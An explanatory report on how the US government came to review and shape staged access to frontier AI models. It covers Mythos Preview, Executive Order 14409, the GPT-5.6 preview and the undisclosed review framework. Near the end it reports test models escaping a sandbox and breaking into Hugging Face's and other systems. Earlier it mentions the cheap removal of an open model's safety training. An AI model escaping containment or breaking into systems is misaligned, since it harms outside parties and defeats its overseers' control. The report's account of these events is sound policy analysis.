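# Government Approval of Staged Access to New Frontier AI Models

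## What staged release is and how governments became involved

Staged release means making a new AI model available to successively larger groups of users instead of to everyone at once. A company might start with a few dozen organisations it trusts, watch what they do with the model, and admit more users as its confidence grows. From 2019 until recently, companies mostly made these decisions themselves. The US government has tested some companies' models before release since 2024. In 2026 it arranged to test models from more companies and also began to weigh in on who could use new models. In June, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave only a small group of trusted partners access to its GPT-5.6 models, and said the government had asked it to.

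These releases concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable in existence when they come out. Models lose this label as more capable ones appear. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, was a frontier model in 2019 but no longer is.

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights. The developer can then let people use the model in two ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud provider, and customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. General availability means that any ordinary customer can use a model. Even then, a hosted model may not be available everywhere. Mosk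 (2026) notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not offer its services in China or Russia.

### Why only hosted access can be withdrawn

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues for hosting models on the grounds that a model is both information and a tool. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives away the information and cannot take it back or stop recipients from passing it on. Hosting the model lets people use the tool while the developer keeps the information. Users have to log in, so the developer can admit some groups before others, limit the number of requests, watch for abuse and close accounts.

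Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that once someone downloads a copy of a model, the developer can no longer monitor its use, revoke access, update its safeguards or retire it. The safeguards inside the copy don't last long either. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model, for under $200 of computing.

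Developers can still release weights in stages, but they can't undo a stage, and one can happen earlier than planned. In 2022, Stability AI planned to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). Hosted models leak too, because customers share passwords and screens, and a determined user can train an imitation on the model's answers. But the company can close an account whose password has been shared.

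### GPT-2, the release scale and structured access

OpenAI ran the best-known early staged release with GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs by predicting one word after another. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would hold back the full model over "concerns about malicious applications". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists these applications as fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media.

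OpenAI released the same model in four sizes, measured in parameters (the numbers in the weights file). It published the 124 million parameter version in February, the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full 1.5 billion version in November. Smaller versions wrote less convincing text, so OpenAI could look for misuse of each before publishing the next. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the larger versions, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface.

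People surveyed by Cornell University gave text from the full GPT-2 model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI took the small gap as a reason to go ahead. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, however, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI published the full model anyway, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse". By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so further delay would have achieved little. The episode is weak evidence on whether staging prevents harm, since the record would look the same if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

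Solaiman later put release methods on a scale of six levels, running from closed to open:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the model.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases the model in steps over a period of time.
3. Hosted: users type requests into a simple interface and get answers.
4. Cloud or API access: outside developers can build on the model and researchers can probe it, while the developer tracks use.
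5. Downloadable: users get the weights, but not every component, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: everything is public.

Moving down this list makes outside research and audits easier and misuse harder to control. Solaiman found that large companies moved towards the closed end after GPT-2. The 2026 releases fit two levels at once, because companies stage them over time and deliver them through hosted interfaces or APIs. *Beyond Release* (2025), a follow-up, argued that the level of release only partly determines access, which in practice also depends on resources and ease of use. A good interface can make even a closed model usable by a malicious user with few computer skills.

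Shevlane's "structured access" is a theory of how to run the hosted levels. It limits who may use a model and for what, and it prevents users from modifying or copying the model. The early example was GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. OpenAI hosted the model, approved users and applications, and classified uses as generally safe, banned, or to be judged case by case. Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as structured access because holding back the larger versions prevented good uses as well as bad ones, and OpenAI had no control over a version once it was released.

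The developer alone made all of these decisions. Some researchers wanted to change that well before any government acted. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, choose who got early access. Auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results, and a board would remove that fear. Shevlane also suggested that governments could set standards for which capabilities developers offer, in what form and to whom.

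### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Staged release went from a research proposal to a White House concern because of cyber capability, a model's ability to find weaknesses in software and to exploit or repair them. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, attributes that decision largely to the model's cyber capability. Anthropic had not trained it for hacking. According to Mosk, the ability came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy.

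In a few weeks of testing, Anthropic's staff had used the model to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

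Government testers also found a large jump. Mosk reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. On ExploitBench, a US government test of how well models turn flaws into working attacks, it scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* described GPT-5.5 in early May as matching Mythos. The test scores do not support that, but Anthropic itself expected others to catch up before long.

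The order in which people get access is especially important for this ability. A list of unknown flaws is equally useful for repairing software and for breaking into it, and whoever has it first gets the advantage. A head start for defenders could therefore do some good even if everyone had the same tool a few months later. Other dangers mattered less in Anthropic's decision. The company judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk of catastrophe from novel chemical or biological weapons would stay low even with general release. It also said that its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required it to hold the model back.

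Anthropic provided this head start through Project Glasswing. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants could use it only for defensive security work, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Independent security researchers, who look for flaws in other companies' software, got no access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, and the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking and patching them.

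Anthropic chose these partners itself, while discussing the model with US officials. Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of the largest banks about the model, according to Mosk. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) lists the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director among those who became more involved. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report from the end of April that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies, reportedly on the grounds that Anthropic lacked the computing power. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that talks about admitting more organisations were under way, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).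 Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 organisations after what the company called several weeks of close collaboration with partners, the security industry and the government.

### The testing agreements and the agencies

The government already had a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. As of May 2026, no statute had established it. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk.

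NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026) announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the agreements as voluntary and focused on national security risks, including cyber, biological and chemical ones.

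This was a change of direction for the Trump administration. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* contrasts it with the earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails, under which observers had expected CAISI to shift from safety to acceleration. The center nevertheless continued testing models.

Three other federal bodies have a part in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 to set up voluntary early review of some frontier models. The National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, belongs to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, issues binding security directives to civilian federal agencies and helps protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals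 and utilities. The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy from within the White House. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, also issued the export control order described below.

### Five roles a government can take

A government can involve itself in a release to very different degrees. In ascending order of power, it can take five roles.

1. Being told. The developer reports on its model, and the decision stays where it was. President Biden's executive order of 2023 asked developers to report on models with potential military uses; Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office.
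2. Testing. Officials examine the model and tell the developer what they found, as CAISI does under its agreements.
3. Advising on who gets access. Officials comment on the list of early users or help to draw it up, as when the White House objected to the wider release of Mythos Preview.
4. Vetoing a release. The model goes out unless the government stops it, or stays out until the government orders it back. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company announced that it had to disable both for every customer in order to comply. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).
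5. Licensing. The law forbids release until a public authority permits it, so an authority that does nothing keeps the product off the market. New medicines in the United States work this way. Executive Order 14409 expressly gives no authority for such a system for AI models, as its text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) makes clear.

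After the June order, Anthropic could switch off two models for all its customers at once because the models were hosted. No order could have achieved this for weights already on other people's machines.

In practice, advice is hard to distinguish from a veto, because a company may treat a request as an order if it expects an order to follow. OpenAI said it limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 in response to a request. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the end of that limited release as the administration lifting restrictions, and reported that the government and the AI companies were negotiating access "case-by-case, in real time".

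## The GPT-5.6 release from first request to general availability

OpenAI began briefing US officials on GPT-5.6 before 12 June 2026, the day the Commerce Department cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's two newest models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* cites an unnamed source who said that OpenAI initiated the briefings and that the White House had been able to preview the model's capabilities.

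On 2 June, the day President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, OpenAI published a policy paper asking for civilian agencies to oversee the safety of frontier models. The company wanted CAISI to do work that the White House had given to the National Security Agency, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still supported the order on social media.

### The request and the staff memo

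OpenAI and federal officials spent weeks discussing how to release GPT-5.6, according to Gizmodo. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch: the Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted to be sure any model that strong had adequate safeguards. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The White House's objection over Mythos Preview in April came after that model's launch.

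On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told staff in a question-and-answer session that GPT-5.6 would go to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. The Information, which broke the story on 25 June, also quoted a memo Altman sent to staff that day. He wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a more general release a "couple of weeks later" if all went well.

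Altman also spoke on the Wednesday with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which summarises The Information's reporting, gives a tenser account. It reports that OpenAI had already shown senior officials its plan for a limited release, and that Lutnick warned the company not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off.

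By this point, AI companies were unsure which agency was in charge. CP24's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026) points out that the request to OpenAI had come from the White House and the order against Anthropic from the Commerce Department.

### Three models for about 20 organisations

OpenAI announced the preview on Friday 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra is a mid-priced model for everyday work, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. The number marks the generation, and each name marks a capability level that OpenAI can update separately.

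OpenAI charges by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Sol costs $5 per million tokens the customer sends and $30 per million the model writes. Terra costs $2.50 and $15, and Luna costs $1 and $6. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous model, was already public.

The government had approved roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). They could use the models through OpenAI's API or through Codex, its tool for writing software. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, says the models were also available through Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock. The preview did not include ChatGPT.

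OpenAI planned to use the preview to test whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work as well as misuse. It warned early users that the models might refuse some legitimate requests, and that some answers would take longer because a larger model would first review the conversation. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that human testers would keep trying to break the safeguards for two more weeks before the public launch. The company also intended to add customers the following week, including some international partners, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

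### Testing in Washington and the public launch

CAISI ran additional tests before the wide release. A source told Axios that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, the same source said the administration had approved a broad launch. Late that night, OpenAI announced that it would release all three models to the public on Thursday.

General availability began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview started and close to the "couple of weeks" in Altman's memo. This was fairly quick compared with the 30 days of early review the executive order allows, although officials had known about the model for weeks before the preview. The models reached ChatGPT, Codex and the API over about 24 hours. Prices stayed the same, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). Free users got Terra in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, a new tool for office tasks,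 while paying subscribers and API customers got Sol.

It is hard to establish how much the government's testing changed. In a television interview on launch day, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. Smillie (2026) noted in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that he did not say what the changes were. According to Quartz's account of the interview, federal reviewers raised concerns that OpenAI had to resolve. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) that Altman also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive".

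OpenAI's documents do not identify the changes Altman mentioned. In its launch post, the company credited "expert organizations" and trusted partners with helping to strengthen the safeguards during the preview, but did not mention CAISI. The risk ratings in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on launch day, were the same as those from 26 June. The changes may have been to the safeguards or to the evidence OpenAI gave officials about them. They may also have been made before the preview, since Altman was describing several weeks of talks.

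### Why OpenAI held back all three models

The reasons that officials and OpenAI gave for caution fit Sol much better than its two siblings. A source told CNN that both the company and the administration saw the new model as "on par" with Mythos, according to CP24. OpenAI's cybersecurity results put Sol in that range. Terra and Luna were closer to GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use. These are the scores that OpenAI published on 9 July, in per cent:

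| Test | GPT-5.5 | Luna | Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag (contest-style hacking puzzles) | 88.1 | 85.2 | 91.8 |
| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating flaws in complex software) | 45.8 | 48.9 | 57.7 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks, from reaching a flaw to running the attacker's code) | 47.9 | 33.2 | 52.9 |
| ExploitGym (turning real flaws into working attacks) | 15.1 | 12.4 | 23.2 |

Luna did worse than GPT-5.5 on every test except SEC-Bench Pro. Terra did better than GPT-5.5 on all four, but its 52.9 on ExploitBench is far below the 74.2 that OpenAI recorded for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench is higher than the 40.7 quoted earlier, so OpenAI's scores are best compared only with each other. On ExploitGym, OpenAI's table lists Sol's result under a six-hour limit and GPT-5.5's under a two-hour limit. If Terra also had six hours, some of its lead over GPT-5.5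 comes from the extra time.

No one involved has publicly explained why Terra and Luna had to wait. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) applies the government's request to the whole family and gives no separate reason for the smaller models. It treats all three as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, which is below "Critical", the top level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling severe risks. That rating could explain why officials wanted time to test all three, but it did not prevent a general release, since it was still in force on 9 July.

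Price is another possible reason. If Terra is about as skilled as GPT-5.5 and costs half as much, an attacker can make twice as many attempts for the same money. OpenAI also reported that all three models got better at hacking tasks when it let them reason for longer, so a cheap model allowed to reason at length could be more dangerous than its standard scores suggest. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that officials raised this.

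Press accounts of the request refer to "GPT-5.6" as if it were a single model, and the most likely explanation for Luna's delay is that OpenAI found it simpler to hold back the whole product line than to argue for exceptions. If so, the delay did little for security, since a model that was stronger on most of these tests was already on sale.

### Who could have said no

OpenAI and the White House have given conflicting accounts of the government's role in the release. The accounts differ on who could have turned down a partner or delayed the public launch.

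| Account | Who could turn down a partner | Who could delay the public launch |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's memo, 25 June: the government is "approving access customer by customer" | The government | Not stated; Altman hoped for a launch soon "if all went well", in The Information's paraphrase |
| OpenAI's announcement, 26 June: partners' participation "has been shared with the government" | OpenAI, which told officials whom it had chosen | OpenAI, acting on a government request |
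| White House official, July: no permission is "required or granted" | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Responding to the Axios report of a green light, the White House official said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", that testing and meetings were voluntary, and that the June order bars mandatory licensing or preclearance. This describes the order correctly. But a list of permitted customers limits a release's scope, so if Altman's memo was accurate, the decision did not rest entirely with OpenAI. The official also had a reason to deny any approval, because it would have closely resembled the preclearance that the order rules out. In June, when reporters first asked about the arrangement, the White House had said only that it was collaborating with AI companies on "shared approaches".

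OpenAI's public wording is also careful. Read literally, "shared with the government" means that officials received a list of names and had no say over it. Yet in the same paragraph OpenAI complained about a "government access process", which suggests that officials did more than receive a list. Its executives were more direct with reporters that day, saying the government had approved the initial users, according to Roytburg and Nolan. OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback. The executives could not share details of how the White House was approving customers, WIRED reported.

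The memo is probably the most accurate of the three accounts about the choice of partners. Altman was writing to employees who needed to know why their customers would have to wait, and he had less need to be diplomatic than in a public announcement. Still, most of the evidence for government approval comes from OpenAI, which might prefer its customers to blame Washington for the delay. An example of officials rejecting a company that OpenAI proposed would help, but no such case has become public.

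The public launch is harder to judge. OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leadership, according to Smillie, but the White House denied that it had one to give. The order did not require OpenAI to wait, so it could legally have launched to everyone on 26 June, but it had good reason to expect trouble if it did. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic after the launch of Fable, even though Anthropic had also talked to officials first. Anthropic had reportedly worked with the government to find security flaws in Fable, and officials raised no objection when it announced the planned release, according to The Decoder. Any developer watching this would have wanted explicit approval, because the lack of an objection had not protected Anthropic.

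Too little is known about Lutnick's warning to tell from it how much freedom OpenAI had. Gizmodo read the warning as advice against starting even the limited preview until other agencies had signed off. OpenAI began the preview two days later. The agencies may have signed off in those two days, which would suggest that OpenAI needed their consent. OpenAI may instead have gone ahead without some of them and suffered no penalty, in which case the warning was ordinary advice. Neither the company nor the government has said which happened.

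The government's role moved up the five-role scale over about a month. Officials were told about the model before 12 June, and CAISI tested it. The government advised on access by asking for a limited preview and commenting on the list of partners. Its formal authority under the executive order went no further. In practice, it had close to a veto over individual partners because OpenAI treated official approval as necessary, and it may have had a veto over the public launch too. Quartz concluded that a voluntary review had turned into a "government-curated access list". The government's role stopped short of licensing because no law forbade OpenAI from releasing the models without permission.

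### OpenAI's objection and why it complied

OpenAI agreed to the request and criticised it in the same announcement. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including developers, businesses, network defenders and partners abroad. In his memo, Altman had more mildly called the arrangement "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios.

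The point about defenders is the most serious part of the objection. OpenAI judged Sol better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. If that is right, restricting the model delays a lot of repair work. But OpenAI also had a commercial interest in launching quickly.

The company said it complied because the limited preview was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", and that it would meanwhile work with the administration on a repeatable process for future models. Its executives told reporters that the voluntary framework the June order called for did not exist yet, so there was no standard procedure to follow. A source described the period to CNN as a "strange moment", according to CP24.

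Altman confirmed on 9 July that OpenAI and the administration were still discussing a possible government stake in the company, according to Quartz. Smillie reports that he also complained of "a lot of inaccuracies" in press accounts of an offer of 5%. The talks give OpenAI another reason to avoid a public fight with the administration, though nothing published connects them to the review of GPT-5.6.

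OpenAI objected to the government's part in choosing users, not to staged release itself. Elsewhere in the announcement, it gave its own reasons for what it called a "phased release", saying that Sol was a large step up in capability and that tests cannot capture every way people might use it or combine it with other tools. OpenAI might therefore have staged the release to some extent even without a government request. It has not said how many partners it would have chosen on its own or how long it would have kept everyone else waiting, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 13-day delay the government caused.

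By launch day Altman was more positive. He told CNBC that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and predicted that the next release would go "much smoother". The GPT-5.6 review was quick, but it was not very understandable, because OpenAI could not explain how officials were approving its customers. Whether it was fair depends on who was turned away and why, which neither OpenAI nor the government has published.

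## How a model is chosen for government review and what the review involves

Officials reviewed GPT-5.6 without a finished procedure. In section 3 of Executive Order 14409, President Trump had given federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to write one. The White House says they met the deadline, but it has kept the procedure secret. Outsiders have the text of the order, accounts from people who know what companies heard at a White House meeting on 4 August, and a few facts that came out in a lawsuit.

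### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order puts three officials in charge: the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war acting through the director of the NSA, and the secretary of homeland security acting through the director of CISA. They must consult the White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director), the president's science adviser, and the commerce secretary (through the director of NIST). CAISI is part of NIST, so it has only an advisory role in designing the process.

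**Clause (a)** requires the officials to develop a classified benchmarking process, a set of scored tests, to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Cyber capability is the only criterion. The clause does not mention biological or chemical weapons, which CAISI's agreements with developers also cover.

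The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) then gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the national cyber director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and other representatives of the War Department. This second list omits the commerce secretary. It is unclear which determination the phrase refers to. On a literal reading, the NSA director sets the threshold, and the order names no one to decide whether a particular model crosses it. The distinction may matter little in practice, because whoever controls a secret threshold largely controls which models are above it.

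Agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer therefore has no right to learn the threshold, and may not be able to run the tests itself before deciding whether to come forward.

**Clause (b): the voluntary framework.** The officials must design a framework under which a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
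2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property apply to this access.
3. Work with the government to select the trusted partners who will get the model early.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Preclearance would require a developer to get approval before each launch. The clause stops agencies from citing section 3 as authority for such a system, but section 5 of the order expressly preserves their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

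Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court. If a review took 45 days, the developer could not sue the government for exceeding the order's 30-day limit.

The order treats designated models as defensive tools as well as risks to examine. Section 2 directs CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

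Lawyers and analysts largely agree on what the order means but stress different parts of it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates a substantial review process. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, focuses more on gaps. Models could escape scrutiny if a major developer declined to take part or if the criteria were too narrow, and reviewers could miss risks if they had too little time.

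### The 30 days come before release to partners

Under clause (b), the government's review window of up to 30 days comes before a model's release to "other trusted partners", which is also how the Congressional Research Service reads it. The word "other" implies that the government itself is the first trusted partner. News reports often get the timing wrong. WCCB Charlotte, a local broadcaster, reported in June that the government could vet models for up to 30 days "before their public release", and Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, made the same mistake in August.

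The two readings give the same result if a developer releases a model to partners and the public on the same day. In a staged release they differ by the length of the partner stage. GPT-5.6 came out before the framework existed, but its release dates show the difference:

| Step | Window before partner release (the order) | Window before public release (the common error) |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest start of government access | 27 May | 9 June |
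| Release to partners | 26 June | 26 June |
| Release to the public | 9 July | 9 July |
| Government's longest head start on the public | 43 days | 30 days |

The starting dates are hypothetical, and 27 May is before Trump signed the order. OpenAI had begun briefing officials on the model by 12 June, at least 14 days before partners got it and 27 days before the public did.

The order sets no minimum or maximum length for the partner stage. For GPT-5.6 it lasted 13 days. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, it had no plan to make the model generally available, and the order would allow that too. Officials who wanted more time could also ask for a longer partner stage without exceeding the 30 days, and the government can keep testing during that stage, as CAISI did with GPT-5.6. The 30-day figure is therefore a poor guide to how long the public will wait for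 a model.

### How the text changed from the May draft

Trump planned to sign an earlier draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares that draft with the order Trump signed on 2 June and finds two notable differences, both in section 3.

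The first was the length of the window, which in the draft gave the government up to 90 days with a covered model before partners received it. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. For a model going to partners on 26 June, a 90-day window would have opened on 28 March, more than a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AI moves fast enough that a model could lose much of its commercial lead in that time.

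The second difference was the commerce secretary's role. The draft had the agencies consult the director of NIST directly, while the signed order routes that consultation through the secretary, Howard Lutnick. Later that month, Lutnick warned OpenAI not to go ahead with its preview until more agencies had signed off. This change may have affected GPT-5.6 more than the shorter window did, since it gave a cabinet member a formal place in the process.

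Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the result "a minor win for the tech industry", but wrote that Sacks had perhaps won the battle to delay the order and "lost the war". He considered the two texts otherwise substantially the same. The government would still set the standard for covered models and help choose the partners, and companies still feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory.

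### What is known of the August framework

On Monday 3 August, a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On Tuesday, White House staff went over the text with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller ones, Forlini reported. The White House did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios.

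All the public details of the framework's contents come from unnamed people who spoke to Axios. The White House has not confirmed any of them. According to Axios, these sources described the framework as follows:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer keeps private, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".
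- Open-weight models fall outside it, and nothing in it should be read as restricting them once developers have released them.
- During the government's 30 days, models must stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
- Employees would have only limited access to the models in that period.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, instead of a single office or agency.

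The reported definition differs from the one in the order. Clause (a) requires a threshold based on tests of cyber capability, while the reported definition uses two broad phrases that could cover risks unrelated to hacking. The classified threshold may give those phrases a precise meaning that the companies did not hear. But one source told Axios that the government was in effect telling developers they would know when they were making a new frontier model. If that is accurate, leading developers identify their own models as covered, while companies just behind them have to guess whether theirs are. Sources expected the framework to exclude many companies with less advanced systems.

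The exclusion of open-weight models is also new. The order refers to "AI models" without distinguishing open from closed ones. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites people familiar with the 4 August meeting who said that participants had discussed open models there. Nvidia staff took part, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent supporter of open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. Nothing published shows that Huang asked for the exclusion. Because of the exclusion, the review does not apply to the only kind of release that a developer can never reverse.

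The order requires security protections for models in the government's hands, and an unreleased frontier model would be a valuable target for theft. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target too. The published account does not make clear whether the limit on employees applies to government staff, the developer's staff or both. If it covered the developer's engineers, it could slow their work on a model in the final weeks before launch.

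Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public release, according to Axios. Test results are more relevant when testers examine nearly the same model that customers will use, but the developer has less time to fix any problems they find. Late review also misses harm that a model does during development. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini reports that Anthropic later confirmed three such break-ins by its own models. The final framework had no process for companies to report such incidents to the public, sources told Axios.

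### Starting a review, running it and acting on the result

The order lets a developer "engage the Federal Government" about a model but doesn't name an office to contact. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI started the briefings itself, using contacts it already had. A company without such contacts, or without an invitation to the August meeting, has no published instructions to follow. It also doesn't know the threshold when deciding whether to ask for a review. In September, around the time of OpenAI's next major release, people familiar with the process told Axios that companies still did not know how to begin, who would review or have access to their models, or how the government defined a covered model.

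It is unclear who reviews the models, partly because the order and actual practice involve different agencies. The order gives the central decision to the NSA, but Axios reported that CAISI tested GPT-5.6. CISA, another of the lead agencies, may have little capacity to spare. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the Trump administration has cut CISA's workforce by a third and pushed almost all of its top career staff to leave. The order provides no new money for the reviews.

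The NSA's position is also awkward because national security agencies want to use these models. On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing those agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Reviewers who know the models well may review them better, but they may be less inclined to delay a model their colleagues want.

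On 29 September, Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Such a reporting line would make it harder to tell whether a delay reflected test results or the president's wishes.

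The order does not describe what happens after a bad result. A high score on the benchmark makes a model a covered frontier model, which is a reason to examine it more closely, but clause (b) contains no test that a covered model must pass before its developer can release it. The order also does not require developers to fix the problems that reviewers find.

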